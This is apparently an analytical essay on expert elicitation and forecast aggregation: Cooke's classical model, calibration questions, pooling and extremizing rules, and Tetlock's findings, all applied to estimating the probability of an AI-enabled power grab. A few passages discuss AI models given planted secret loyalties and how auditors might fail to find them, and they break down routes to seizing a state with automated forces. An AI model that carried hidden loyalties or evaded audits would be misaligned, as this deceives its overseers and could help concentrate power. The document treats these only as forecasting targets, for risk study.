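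Cooke (2013) replies in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that Clemen's test is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert fits the remaining data four times as well as the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the removed tail. Removing a head instead lowers the forecast for heads to 32%, which the analyst then tests on that head. Over all ten tosses, this makes the combination appear to fit the data almost 90 times worse than it does.

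Cooke's example shows that the bias can be large, but not how much it affected Clemen's 14 studies. It also shows a weakness of the model, which is that one question can change the weights a great deal. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which one of the 23 calibration questions Cooke removed.

Colson and Cooke tried to reduce both problems by holding back more questions. They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten questions). Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues repeated the exercise on the larger collection.

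Performance weighting's advantage was much smaller than before. In the 33 studies, the typical ratio of the two methods' scores fell from 3.4 to 1.4. Performance weighting was also somewhat less well calibrated than equal weighting on the new questions, with an average statistical accuracy of 0.43 against 0.54 across the 49 studies. Colson and Cooke call this an out-of-sample penalty. Performance weighting still came out ahead because its information score was about twice as high. Someone mainly worried about overconfidence could therefore choose equal weighting based on the same results.

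These comparisons also have weaknesses. A study with ten calibration questions leaves only two for the test, which is very few for measuring calibration, although this affects both methods equally. Six of the 33 studies came from one project on children's health insurance, so the results are less independent than the significance tests assume. Much of the favorable evidence also comes from Cooke and collaborators. Two other researchers, Lin and Cheng, used Clemen's procedure and found a significant advantage for performance weighting in a set of 28 studies but not in a larger set of 40. Cooke reports that Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those of the original studies.

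Many readers care more about a panel's best guess than about its ranges. Cooke and colleagues compared several ways of producing one. Simply averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.58 times as large as those of the performance-weighted combination's median, and 1.29 times as large as those of the median from an equally weighted combination of the experts' distributions. These ratios suggest that combining distributions with equal weights produces errors only about 22% larger than performance weighting does. The comparison used the same questions that had set the weights, so the difference on new questions is probably smaller.

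Colson and Cooke cite a separate analysis of older studies that did use new questions. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions come from splitting the same few dozen studies in every possible way, so they add much less certainty than 75 million independent predictions would.

Performance weighting helps most when the panel includes at least one statistically accurate expert. In the 49 studies, its score on new questions was typically 2.1 times that of equal weighting when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and only 1.2 times when it was not. Hemming and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to their forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that the weights can improve on IDEA's usual equal weighting, but that users cannot count on an improvement in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware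 Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's weights on panels of language models and found that they gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not best on every measure. Their advantage was clearest when some of the models were unreliable.

### How many calibration questions are enough

Cooke (2013) used simulations to estimate how often a bad expert would outscore a good one. The bad expert is severely overconfident, with only 60% of the true values falling inside ranges that should contain 90%. With five calibration questions, this expert has a 24% chance of scoring higher than a perfectly calibrated one. With ten questions, the chance is 14%. Cooke's rule of thumb is that telling the two apart reliably takes about 20 questions. Milder overconfidence, with 80% of the true values inside the 90%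 ranges, is hard to distinguish from perfect calibration even with 50 questions.

Most studies have used about ten questions with known answers. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or longer with up to 35 target questions, although they say this guideline comes from experience, not from research on how experts behave. Adding experts may also help. In *Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, De Nooy (2025) removed experts and questions one at a time from the 49 studies. Combinations from larger panels changed less, while extra questions made only some types of combination more stable.

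These results suggest using the scores mainly to identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow. The results give little reason to prefer an expert who scored 0.6 to one who scored 0.4.

### Turning a power grab into a quantity

The model scores the ranges experts give for quantities. Whether someone will use AI to seize control of a state by 2040 is a yes-or-no question, so an expert who answers 5% gives no quantiles to compare with the outcome.

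In 1991, Cooke proposed a version of the model for yes-or-no events. Hanea and Nane report that few people have applied it, that the model's standard software doesn't include it, and that it needs many more calibration questions than the usual version. Needing more questions would be especially troublesome for political catastrophes. If the calibration events were as rare as coups in a typical country, with perhaps a 2% chance each, an analyst would need 50 questions to expect a single yes.

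Cooke opposes the alternative of weighting experts by their Brier scores. In Cooke's example, two forecasters predict rain on 1,000 days, each using the same ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, equally often. When the first says 15%, it rains 15% of the time, and the other figures match in the same way. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when the forecast is above 50%. The first is perfectly calibrated but has the worse Brier score, 0.17 to 0.08, which Cooke regards as a defect in the score. A farmer would probably prefer the second forecaster, though, whose forecasts were on the correct side of 50% every day. The disagreement is over whether calibration should count for more than the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

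The remaining option is to change the target question. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) did this for a political event without a close precedent. It asked experts how much the price of each type of food would change under a given Brexit scenario, rather than how likely the scenario was, and took its calibration questions from past price changes. A panel on power grabs could likewise estimate how many people would have to cooperate if a head of state tried to rule through automated security forces. That estimate would help in judging how feasible the attempt was, but not how likely anyone was to make it.

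Asking experts how many countries will suffer a power grab doesn't work well, because the model requires three different quantiles, and an expert who thinks zero is the most likely number would have to give zero for at least two of them. Hanea and Nane describe the same problem with experts who estimate how many of ten coral reefs will become diseased.

Asking for a date is more promising. Suppose the panel must say in what year the first AI-enabled power grab will occur, and one expert gives 2040, 2100 and 2300 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. This expert puts the chance of a power grab by 2040 at 5%. The model spreads the next 45% evenly over the 60 years to 2100, so the chance by 2052 is 5% + 45% × 12/60 = 14%. The analyst can calculate a probability for any year in this way and use the weights to combine it with the other experts' probabilities.

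This approach has two drawbacks. First, experts who think that a power grab will probably never happen have no median date, so the analyst would have to let them name one in the distant future. Second, the model is unreliable for probabilities below 5%, where many people's estimates for the next few years would lie. If the span starts in 2027, the model puts our expert's probability of a power grab by 2030 at 3/13 × 5% = 1.2%. The expert never gave this figure, which follows from the convention of spreading probability evenly and from the analyst's choice of starting year.

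An analyst could also break the risk into measurable parts, such as the share of an army's units that can operate without human approval and the time it takes to discover a hidden loyalty in an AI system. The classical model is well suited to estimating these quantities. But someone must still decide how to combine them into a probability, and no calibration question tests that decision.

### Five possible calibration questions

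Hanea and Nane prefer calibration questions that ask experts for predictions in their own field and can be checked soon after the elicitation. Questions about past data from the same field, or predictions in a neighboring one, are acceptable substitutes. The questions should have the same format as the target questions and require judgment, since a memory test would reward the wrong skill. The following five are for a panel that will estimate the date of the first AI-enabled power grab. Experts would give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each.

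| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| How many days after January 1 will the next coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition begin? | Knowledge of how often coups are attempted |
| In countries whose leader won re-election this year, how much will the average score for judicial constraints on the executive change in the next release of V-Dem, a dataset that rates democratic institutions? | Judgment of how fast elected leaders weaken the courts |
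| How many days will pass before a freely downloadable AI model matches today's best score on a named benchmark? | Judgment of how long exclusive access to the best AI lasts |
| In an upcoming exercise, what percentage of AI models with a deliberately planted secret loyalty will auditors identify? | Judgment of how easily secret loyalties escape detection |
| What percentage of a named defense ministry's spending on AI software next year will go to its largest supplier? | Judgment of how dependent armies are on one company |

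The first and third questions are about waiting times, as is the target question. The fourth and fifth depend on figures that an AI laboratory and a ministry might not agree to share. Five questions are far too few, but three versions of each, with different countries, benchmarks and ministries, would make 15.

Most panelists would know the politics or the AI but not both. The method tolerates this fairly well, because experts can score high on statistical accuracy without knowing the subject. A scholar of coups who knows little about AI benchmarks can answer the third question with a range from one month to five years and still be perfectly calibrated. The wide range lowers the scholar's information score, but that score affects the weight much less than statistical accuracy does. A scholar who gave a narrow range and missed would lose much more weight. If the two groups were good at different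 things, the analyst could give them separate calibration questions and use each group only for its own part of the problem. Hanea and Nane suggest this for panels that span several disciplines.

The questions would not be fully independent, though the formula for statistical accuracy assumes they are. If AI progress suddenly sped up, an expert might miss every question about benchmarks for the same reason, and the formula would treat these misses as separate failures. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) addresses this with a correction based on the design effect, a measure of how much dependence reduces the information in a sample. An analyst can also reduce the problem by choosing questions that experts are unlikely to miss for the same reason.

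### Why success on these questions may not carry over

Colson and Cooke test weights on calibration questions held out from the same set. They found that skill carries over from one question about, say, carp in Lake Erie to another, but their method can't test whether it carries over to a target question of a different kind. A question about the first AI-enabled power grab is very different from a calibration question about next year's coup attempts.

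Analysts in other fields take similar steps. Hanea and Nane mention a parasite that had begun to infect a new species of oyster. No data existed on the parasite in that oyster, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same one. They had some biological reason to expect the pairings to behave alike. Coups by human soldiers are a weaker guide to coups with automated ones, for the reasons Davidson and colleagues give. The people involved would also adapt. For example, auditors who find most of the loyalties planted by their colleagues might find none of those planted by a chief executive who knew how the audit worked.

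Calibration questions also reveal very little about how well experts judge small probabilities. Across 15 questions, fewer than one true value should fall below a perfectly calibrated expert's 5% quantiles on average. Fifteen questions therefore can't show whether a panel's members can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, even if all of them score well.

The few political panels in the Delft data give no special reason for confidence. On a terrorism panel of seven experts, the expert with the best combined score had a statistical accuracy of only 0.02. But performance weighting raised the combination's statistical accuracy from 0.06 to 0.39 on the questions that set the weights, and it kept some of its advantage on new questions. On a later panel about political violence, with 16 experts and 21 questions, the best expert had one of the lowest statistical accuracy scores among the best experts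 from all the studies, though longer tests make low scores more likely. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants' accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate with their views on long-run risk, so weighting them by that accuracy would not have settled who was right.

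## Combining the judgments of political scientists and AI researchers

Performance weights determine how much each expert counts, but the analyst also needs a formula for combining the forecasts. Suppose five equally weighted experts put the chance of an AI-enabled power grab by a certain date at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. Three common formulas give these results:

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
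| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 10.6% |
| Median | the middle forecast, in order of size | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p) | 2.7% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% chance has odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. For the last row, the analyst converts the five forecasts to odds (0.001, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.111 and 0.667), multiplies them and takes the fifth root, which is 0.0273. Dividing this by 1.0273 converts it back to a probability. Statisticians also call this rule logarithmic pooling, because it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. They call the arithmetic mean a linear pool.

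The experts' opinions are the same in every row, but the highest result is five times the lowest. The best rule depends on what the experts know and how much of that knowledge they share.

### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean is correct when one expert has the right probability and the analyst can't tell which one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea whom to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. In the panel of five, a one-in-five chance that the 40% expert is right adds 8 percentage points alone. This reasoning suits a panel whose members disagree about how the world works, such as whether soldiers' loyalty still decides who rules or automation has made it irrelevant.

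Very low forecasts barely affect the arithmetic mean. If the lowest forecast had been 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would still be 10.6%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 1.1%. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows why sensitivity to low forecasts can be useful, with an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and each gives a 0.04% chance to the bed they checked and 49.98% to each of the others. The arithmetic mean leaves the third bed at 49.98%, while logarithmic pooling raises it to about 95%.

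One AI researcher might estimate 0.1% based on a thorough search for hidden loyalties, while another might give the same figure without checking because the idea sounds far-fetched. Taking the geometric mean would let both answers lower the panel's estimate by the same amount.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, favor geometric pooling for experts who have the same information but interpret it differently. One advantage is that the result doesn't depend on whether news arrives before or after the analyst combines the forecasts. Suppose the experts at 1% and 10% learn something that multiplies the odds by four. Geometric pooling gives 11.8% in either case. The arithmetic mean gives 17.3% if the news arrives before the forecasts are combined and 18.9% if it arrives afterwards, so someone who controlled when the news arrived could influence the result. Dietrich and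 List defend the arithmetic mean only as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, though the case of one correct expert suggests that it can sometimes also be the most accurate rule.

The median makes sense if experts are as likely to guess too high as too low and some may be far off. If the highest forecast rose from 40% to 90%, the median would stay at 2%, which helps when the highest forecaster has misread the question. But if only the experts who forecast 10% and 40% know how armies buy software, taking the median discards most of what they know.

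### Extremizing

All three rules give a result within the range of the experts' forecasts, which can be too cautious when the experts have separate evidence for the same conclusion. In another of Neyman's examples, two experts estimate the chance that a coin, which may be biased to any degree, will land heads. Both start at 50%, and each moves to 67% after seeing one practice toss land heads. The combined forecast should be 67% if they watched the same toss, but 75% if they watched different ones.

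Forecasters often correct for this by pushing the combined forecast away from 50%, which they call extremizing. The usual formula raises the odds to a power, a:

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 1, the forecast stays the same. With a = 2, a forecast of 67% becomes 80%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this might help. People who know they are missing evidence keep their forecasts moderate, even though the group as a whole may have much of that evidence. Random errors also pull the mean toward the middle, because a forecast that should be 99% can be far too low but only slightly too high. These errors don't affect the median in the same way, so it should need less extremizing. The researchers tested this on 80 questions about international events, after dividing the forecasters by their self-rated expertise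 on each question.

| Self-rated expertise and rule | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| High, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Low, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Low, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Baron and colleagues chose the values of a that scored best on these same questions, so the gains on new questions would probably be smaller. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 people to develop a rule that averages log odds and then extremizes them. According to Neyman, a value of 2 worked well on that paper's data.

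The more information a panel's members have already shared, the less extremizing their combined forecast needs. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recommends little extremizing for people who work closely together and a lot for forecasts from widely different sources. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs almost none. A panel that has just finished a Delphi or IDEA exercise has also shared much of its evidence. Extremizing is better suited to forecasts from political scientists and AI researchers who have never met.

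For power grabs, however, 50% is a poor starting point. Neyman recommends pushing forecasts away from the prior, which is the probability that everyone would have given before seeing their own evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also recommends taking the prior into account, and describes cases in which the combined forecast should become less extreme. Take the panel's geometric mean of 2.7% and double its distance, in log odds, from three possible priors:

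- from 50%, the result is 0.07%
- from 5%, the result is 1.4%
- from 1%, the result is 6.9%

The first and last of these differ almost a hundredfold. If experts began at 1% and found reasons for concern, their combined forecast should be higher than a typical member's, but the standard formula would make it lower. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that, under its model, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt. But experts are unlikely to agree on a prior for an event with no precedent, and without an agreed prior an analyst would do better not to adjust the combined forecast.

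### Dividing the question between the disciplines

AI researchers know more about what AI systems will be able to do. Political scientists know more about why people try to seize power and how institutions respond. When either group gives an overall probability, part of it is a guess about the other group's subject. An analyst can avoid this by splitting the question:

P(power grab) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(S | A and C)

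Here C means that by 2040 AI systems can replace most of the soldiers and officials a ruler needs, A means that someone uses them to try to seize a state by that date, and S means that the attempt succeeds. In the following example, all the numbers are invented:

| | Capability | Attempt, given capability | Success, given attempt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 60% | 50% | 60% | 18% |
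| Political scientist | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Each on their own subject | 60% | 10% | 20% | 1.2% |

The arithmetic mean of the two overall forecasts is 9.1%, and the geometric mean of odds is 2.1%. Using each expert's estimates only for their own subject gives just 1.2%, because the AI researcher's high overall forecast came mainly from pessimism about politics. Averaging both experts' estimates for each step before multiplying gives 35% × 30% × 40% = 4.2%, less than half the 9.1% from multiplying first and averaging afterwards. A panel that forecasts in steps therefore has to decide in advance whether to average or multiply first.

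Giving AI researchers more weight on capabilities and political scientists more weight on power grabs is simpler than splitting the question, but Dietrich and List warn that changing the weights from one event to another can produce inconsistent probabilities. Suppose an AI researcher gives the capability a 5% chance and a power grab that requires it 1%, while a political scientist says 50% and 20%. If each gets 90% of the weight on their own subject, the panel puts the capability at 9.5% and the power grab at 18.1%, even though the power grab can't happen without the capability. Splitting the question avoids this contradiction. The political scientist's figures imply a 40% chance of a power grab given the capability, and multiplying that by the AI researcher's 5% gives a 2% chance of a power grab.

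Splitting the question also helps show where groups disagree. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a survey that followed the 2022 tournament on existential risk. Superforecasters had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and AI experts had put it at 2%, about nine times as high. When asked in the survey to assume that AI able to replace human labor would exist by 2070, the two groups gave median estimates for extinction of 1% and 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so different views about how soon such AI would arrive explain only a modest part of the gap. The comparison is rough because the survey question covered extinction from any cause.

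### Where the split can go wrong

The steps influence one another. People are more likely to attempt a power grab when they expect it to succeed, so attempts will tend to occur when the chance of success is higher. Suppose that, given the capability, there is a 50% chance that one organization will control the best AI and a 50% chance that many organizations will have it. If one organization controls it, the chance of an attempt is 18% and the chance that an attempt would succeed is 35%. If many have it, the chances are 2% and 5%. These average to the political scientist's 10% and 20%. But 90% of attempts happen when one organization is in control, so the chance of success given an attempt is 32%, and the overall probability rises from 1.2% to 1.9%.

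A political scientist who pictured an average country when answering the last question would make this mistake without noticing. The analyst can reduce the risk by asking about each situation separately, or by describing an attempt that has already begun and asking what must have been true beforehand.

The formula also leaves out some routes to seizing power, such as using weaker AI that could not replace most soldiers. If there is a 40% chance that the capability is missing, a 5% chance of such an attempt in that case, and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds, this route adds 40% × 5% × 10% = 0.2 percentage points. The executive coup may be a bigger omission, because a leader might carry one out without doing anything that a panel would count as an attempt.

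These problems tend to get worse as the number of steps grows. During the 2016 US primaries, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2% overall. By the time Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, while Silver's method implied 25%. Yudkowsky thinks people fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier steps had happened. People also forget alternative routes, and they avoid giving very high probabilities to single steps. If each of six steps has a 90% chance, the overall chance is 53%, but a cautious forecaster who says 80% for each step gets 26%.

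Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is sound if the probabilities are right, though Yudkowsky calls the method the multiple-stage fallacy. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky also criticized, replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps and that the alternative routes were much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Silver's miss is a single, memorable case, and doesn't show how often multiplying misleads people.

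*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which a long list of alternative routes makes an event look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of 9.6%, but rounding each one up to 5% gives 40%. The framing of a question can therefore favor one answer. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the report under review asks how a catastrophe would come about, when it could have asked how the world would reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. Likewise, a panel would probably give a higher estimate if it listed all the safeguards that have to hold than if it listed what a plotter needs.

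Both groups may also overlook the steps between developing an AI capability and putting it to use. An AI researcher may say that the capability exists once a system passes its tests. A political scientist asked to assume the capability may picture an army that has already bought the systems, trained with them and dismissed the soldiers they replace. Procurement could take years, or parliament could forbid it, and neither expert would have estimated the chance of such a delay or ban. The AI researcher may also assume that laws will stay as they are, while the political scientist may assume that AI will remain much like today's chatbots.

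Such differences can be hard to see from the numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI and skeptics expected mostly different developments to change their minds. The worried group cared most about whether researchers could keep AI systems under control, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A written description of the world in which the capability exists, including who owns the systems and which armies use them, would give both disciplines the same thing to judge. But a more detailed description is less likely to match what happens, and the panel would need further descriptions to cover the other possibilities.

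### Splitting compared with pooling

Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with some bearing on attempted power grabs in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*. In April 2019, they asked 96 people in Spain whether each of three well-known figures would take a certain action within 30 days. For the question of whether Theresa May would call an election, participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated the lowest chance of winning at which she would call one, and her actual chance of winning. Finally, they answered the original question again.

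The researchers turned the two estimates into a forecast in four ways. In the simplest, May would certainly call an election if her chance of winning was above her threshold, and certainly would not if it was below. This method's forecasts were less accurate than the direct ones. The other three methods allowed for uncertainty about her reasoning, and all were more accurate than the direct forecasts. One of these three divided the chance of winning by the sum of that chance and the threshold, so a 20% chance and an 80% threshold gave a 20% probability of an election.

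This is weaker support for splitting questions into parts than it seems. The experiment had only three questions, and about half of the forecasts from every formula scored worse than always answering 50%. When forecasts are this poor, any method that moves them toward 50% will tend to improve the average score. One of the successful formulas can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%, whatever the participants say, which makes it useless for an event that may have a 1% chance. Gomez and colleagues also had every participant answer every part, so the experiment didn't test dividing the parts among specialists.

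The theoretical case for dividing the question into steps is strongest when each group knows its own step much better than the other group does, and when a few steps cover nearly all the routes. Pooling overall probabilities works better if the experts understand the whole problem, or if they account for routes that the analyst left out. For power grabs, the first condition for dividing the question holds fairly well, but a few steps do not cover nearly all the routes.

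It therefore makes sense to ask experts for both the probability of each step and a direct forecast of the outcome. If the step probabilities multiply to 1% and the same experts' direct forecasts average 9%, the panel can look for a route the steps leave out or a step that somebody misjudged, and then forecast the outcome again. In Gomez and colleagues' experiment, about 30% of direct forecasts fell on the opposite side of 50% from the probability implied by the same person's answers to the parts. Most people left their direct forecasts unchanged after working through the parts, but the Brier scores of the forecasts they did revise improved by an average of 0.05.

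## How accurate experts have been about political events

Combining forecasts can cancel some of the experts' errors, but it can't add knowledge that none of them have. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years measuring how well political experts predict events, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock and others have since tested ways to improve forecasts. A separate project has asked political scientists about events more similar to a power grab, such as election violence and the prosecution of a president's opponents.

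### Tetlock's study

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) reports that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Each question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the experts divided ten points among them to show how likely each was. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) counts 82,361 forecasts, while *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives about 29,000. The two figures roughly agree if the larger one counts each of the three outcomes separately.

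Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did slightly better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule of predicting more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. Experts were no more accurate inside their own field than outside it. Summaries of the study often leave out that the experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

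The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. The question about economic growth, for example, offered only three plausible ranges, so nobody could lose points by predicting growth of a million percent. Experts would have beaten random guessing by more if some of the questions had been easy. This objection doesn't explain why experts did worse than the simple rule on the same questions. A better defense of the experts is that they answered anonymously and probably quickly, with nothing to gain from being right.

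The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who builds forecasting models, replies in *Judging Judgment* that some models have outperformed both experts and rival models in hundreds of published real-time forecasts. This supports Tetlock's finding that formal methods can beat unaided judgment. But the rules and models in Tetlock's study used past data on elections, growth and similar outcomes. A rule that predicts "more of the same" would assign an AI-enabled power grab a probability of zero, and a statistical model would have no past cases to learn from.

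### Which experts did better

The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their experience or political ideology. Tetlock called the two groups foxes and hedgehogs, after a line of Greek poetry in which the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied a favorite theory to everything and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources, doubted grand theories and changed their minds more readily, and they had better calibration and discrimination. Tschoegl and Armstrong report that neither group beat simple rules, while Gardner and Tetlock write that foxes sometimes beat the extrapolation rule by a small margin.

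Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds after a surprise with how far their earlier answers implied they should. Foxes made 59% of the implied change and hedgehogs 19%, according to Collins. If an expert's earlier answers implied that their confidence in a theory should drop from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

The organizers of a panel on power grabs therefore shouldn't choose people for their prominence. Tetlock argues that television favors hedgehogs because they are dramatic and sure of themselves. A panel with several hedgehogs can still do well if they disagree with one another. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' extreme errors pointed in different directions and largely canceled out,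 which would not happen on a panel where everyone held the same strong theory about AI.

In one exercise, Tetlock split a question into parts. Experts first gave the chance that Canada would break up, then gave probabilities for many detailed scenarios that combined separatist election victories, referendum results and economic downturns. These probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among foxes. Foxes seem to have been good at imagining how each scenario could come about. After the foxes adjusted their figures to add up to 1, their forecasts were only as accurate as the hedgehogs'. Listing a dozen routes to an AI-enabled power grab could therefore make the forecasts of a panel's best members less accurate.

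### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Most of Tetlock's questions could be answered within five years. In 1988 and 1997, he also asked small groups for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which could be checked in 2022. The groups estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which would see their borders change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

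| Topic | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border change and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons predicted proliferation clearly better than the other forecasters. They also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on borders had no advantage. The difference may be that a nuclear program takes years and leaves evidence that a specialist can interpret. By this reasoning, experts might be better at forecasting when an army will be able to replace its soldiers with machines than whether a general will use them against the government.

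The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, so a few cases had a large effect on the scores. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and disappeared if a nuclear war had occurred.

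The forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round anything below about 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. On a question about power grabs, a forecaster who thought the probability was 0.1% and one who thought it was 4% would both have answered zero.

### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments the team ran on its own forecasters.

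The first two years covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate education. The project assigned them at random to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Team members discussed the questions on a website and shared news.

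The table gives average second-year Brier scores for questions open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, so the scores here are half of theirs. The conversion is exact for yes-or-no questions, which were the majority.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
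| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Forty-five minutes of training improved the scores of people working alone by 8% or 9%. In teams, training made a difference only in the middle of the period a question was open. Working in a team helped more than training did, especially near the end of that period. These results favor discussion more than Dalkey's Delphi experiments did, perhaps because these teams had months to gather evidence rather than one session to argue. But the teams were also given extra instruction in giving reasons and criticizing one another's forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of discussion alone.

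The project chose the top 2% of its first-year forecasters, 60 people, as superforecasters and placed them in five elite teams. Their scores did not fall back toward the average in the second year, as they should have if luck had produced them, so some of their skill was real. But no comparable group of top forecasters worked outside the elite teams, so the effect of selecting them is hard to separate from the effect of putting them together. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analyzed 743 of the project's participants and found that the more accurate ones tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open-minded habits of thought.

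Every group's forecasts became much more accurate as the deadline approached. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and untrained people working alone did about as well in the last week as superforecasters had done in the first. People forecasting a power grab by 2040 are years from the deadline, and the experiments don't show how much of the superforecasters' lead would remain over such a long period.

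*Forecasting Tournaments* attributes improvements of roughly 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training them and having them work together. It attributes the largest improvement, 35%, to the algorithm that combined their forecasts. That algorithm made the group's forecast more extreme, which is hard to justify when experts have no agreed prior.

*The Probability Conflation*, a reply to a later paper by Tetlock and others, argues that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the methods used to assess extreme risks. Part of the problem is how tournaments are scored. If a forecaster gives 1% to a catastrophe that then happens, the error adds only 0.005 to their average Brier score over 199 questions. Someone could therefore win a tournament by forecasting resignations and oil prices well, despite being badly wrong about the most important event.

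### Whether superforecasters beat specialists

In a study by Goldstein and others, the best of several ways of combining the Good Judgment Project's forecasts beat an internal prediction market for intelligence analysts by about 30%. The combined forecasts included those of thousands of ordinary forecasters, and the study did not test superforecasters separately. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, traced to this study the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%.

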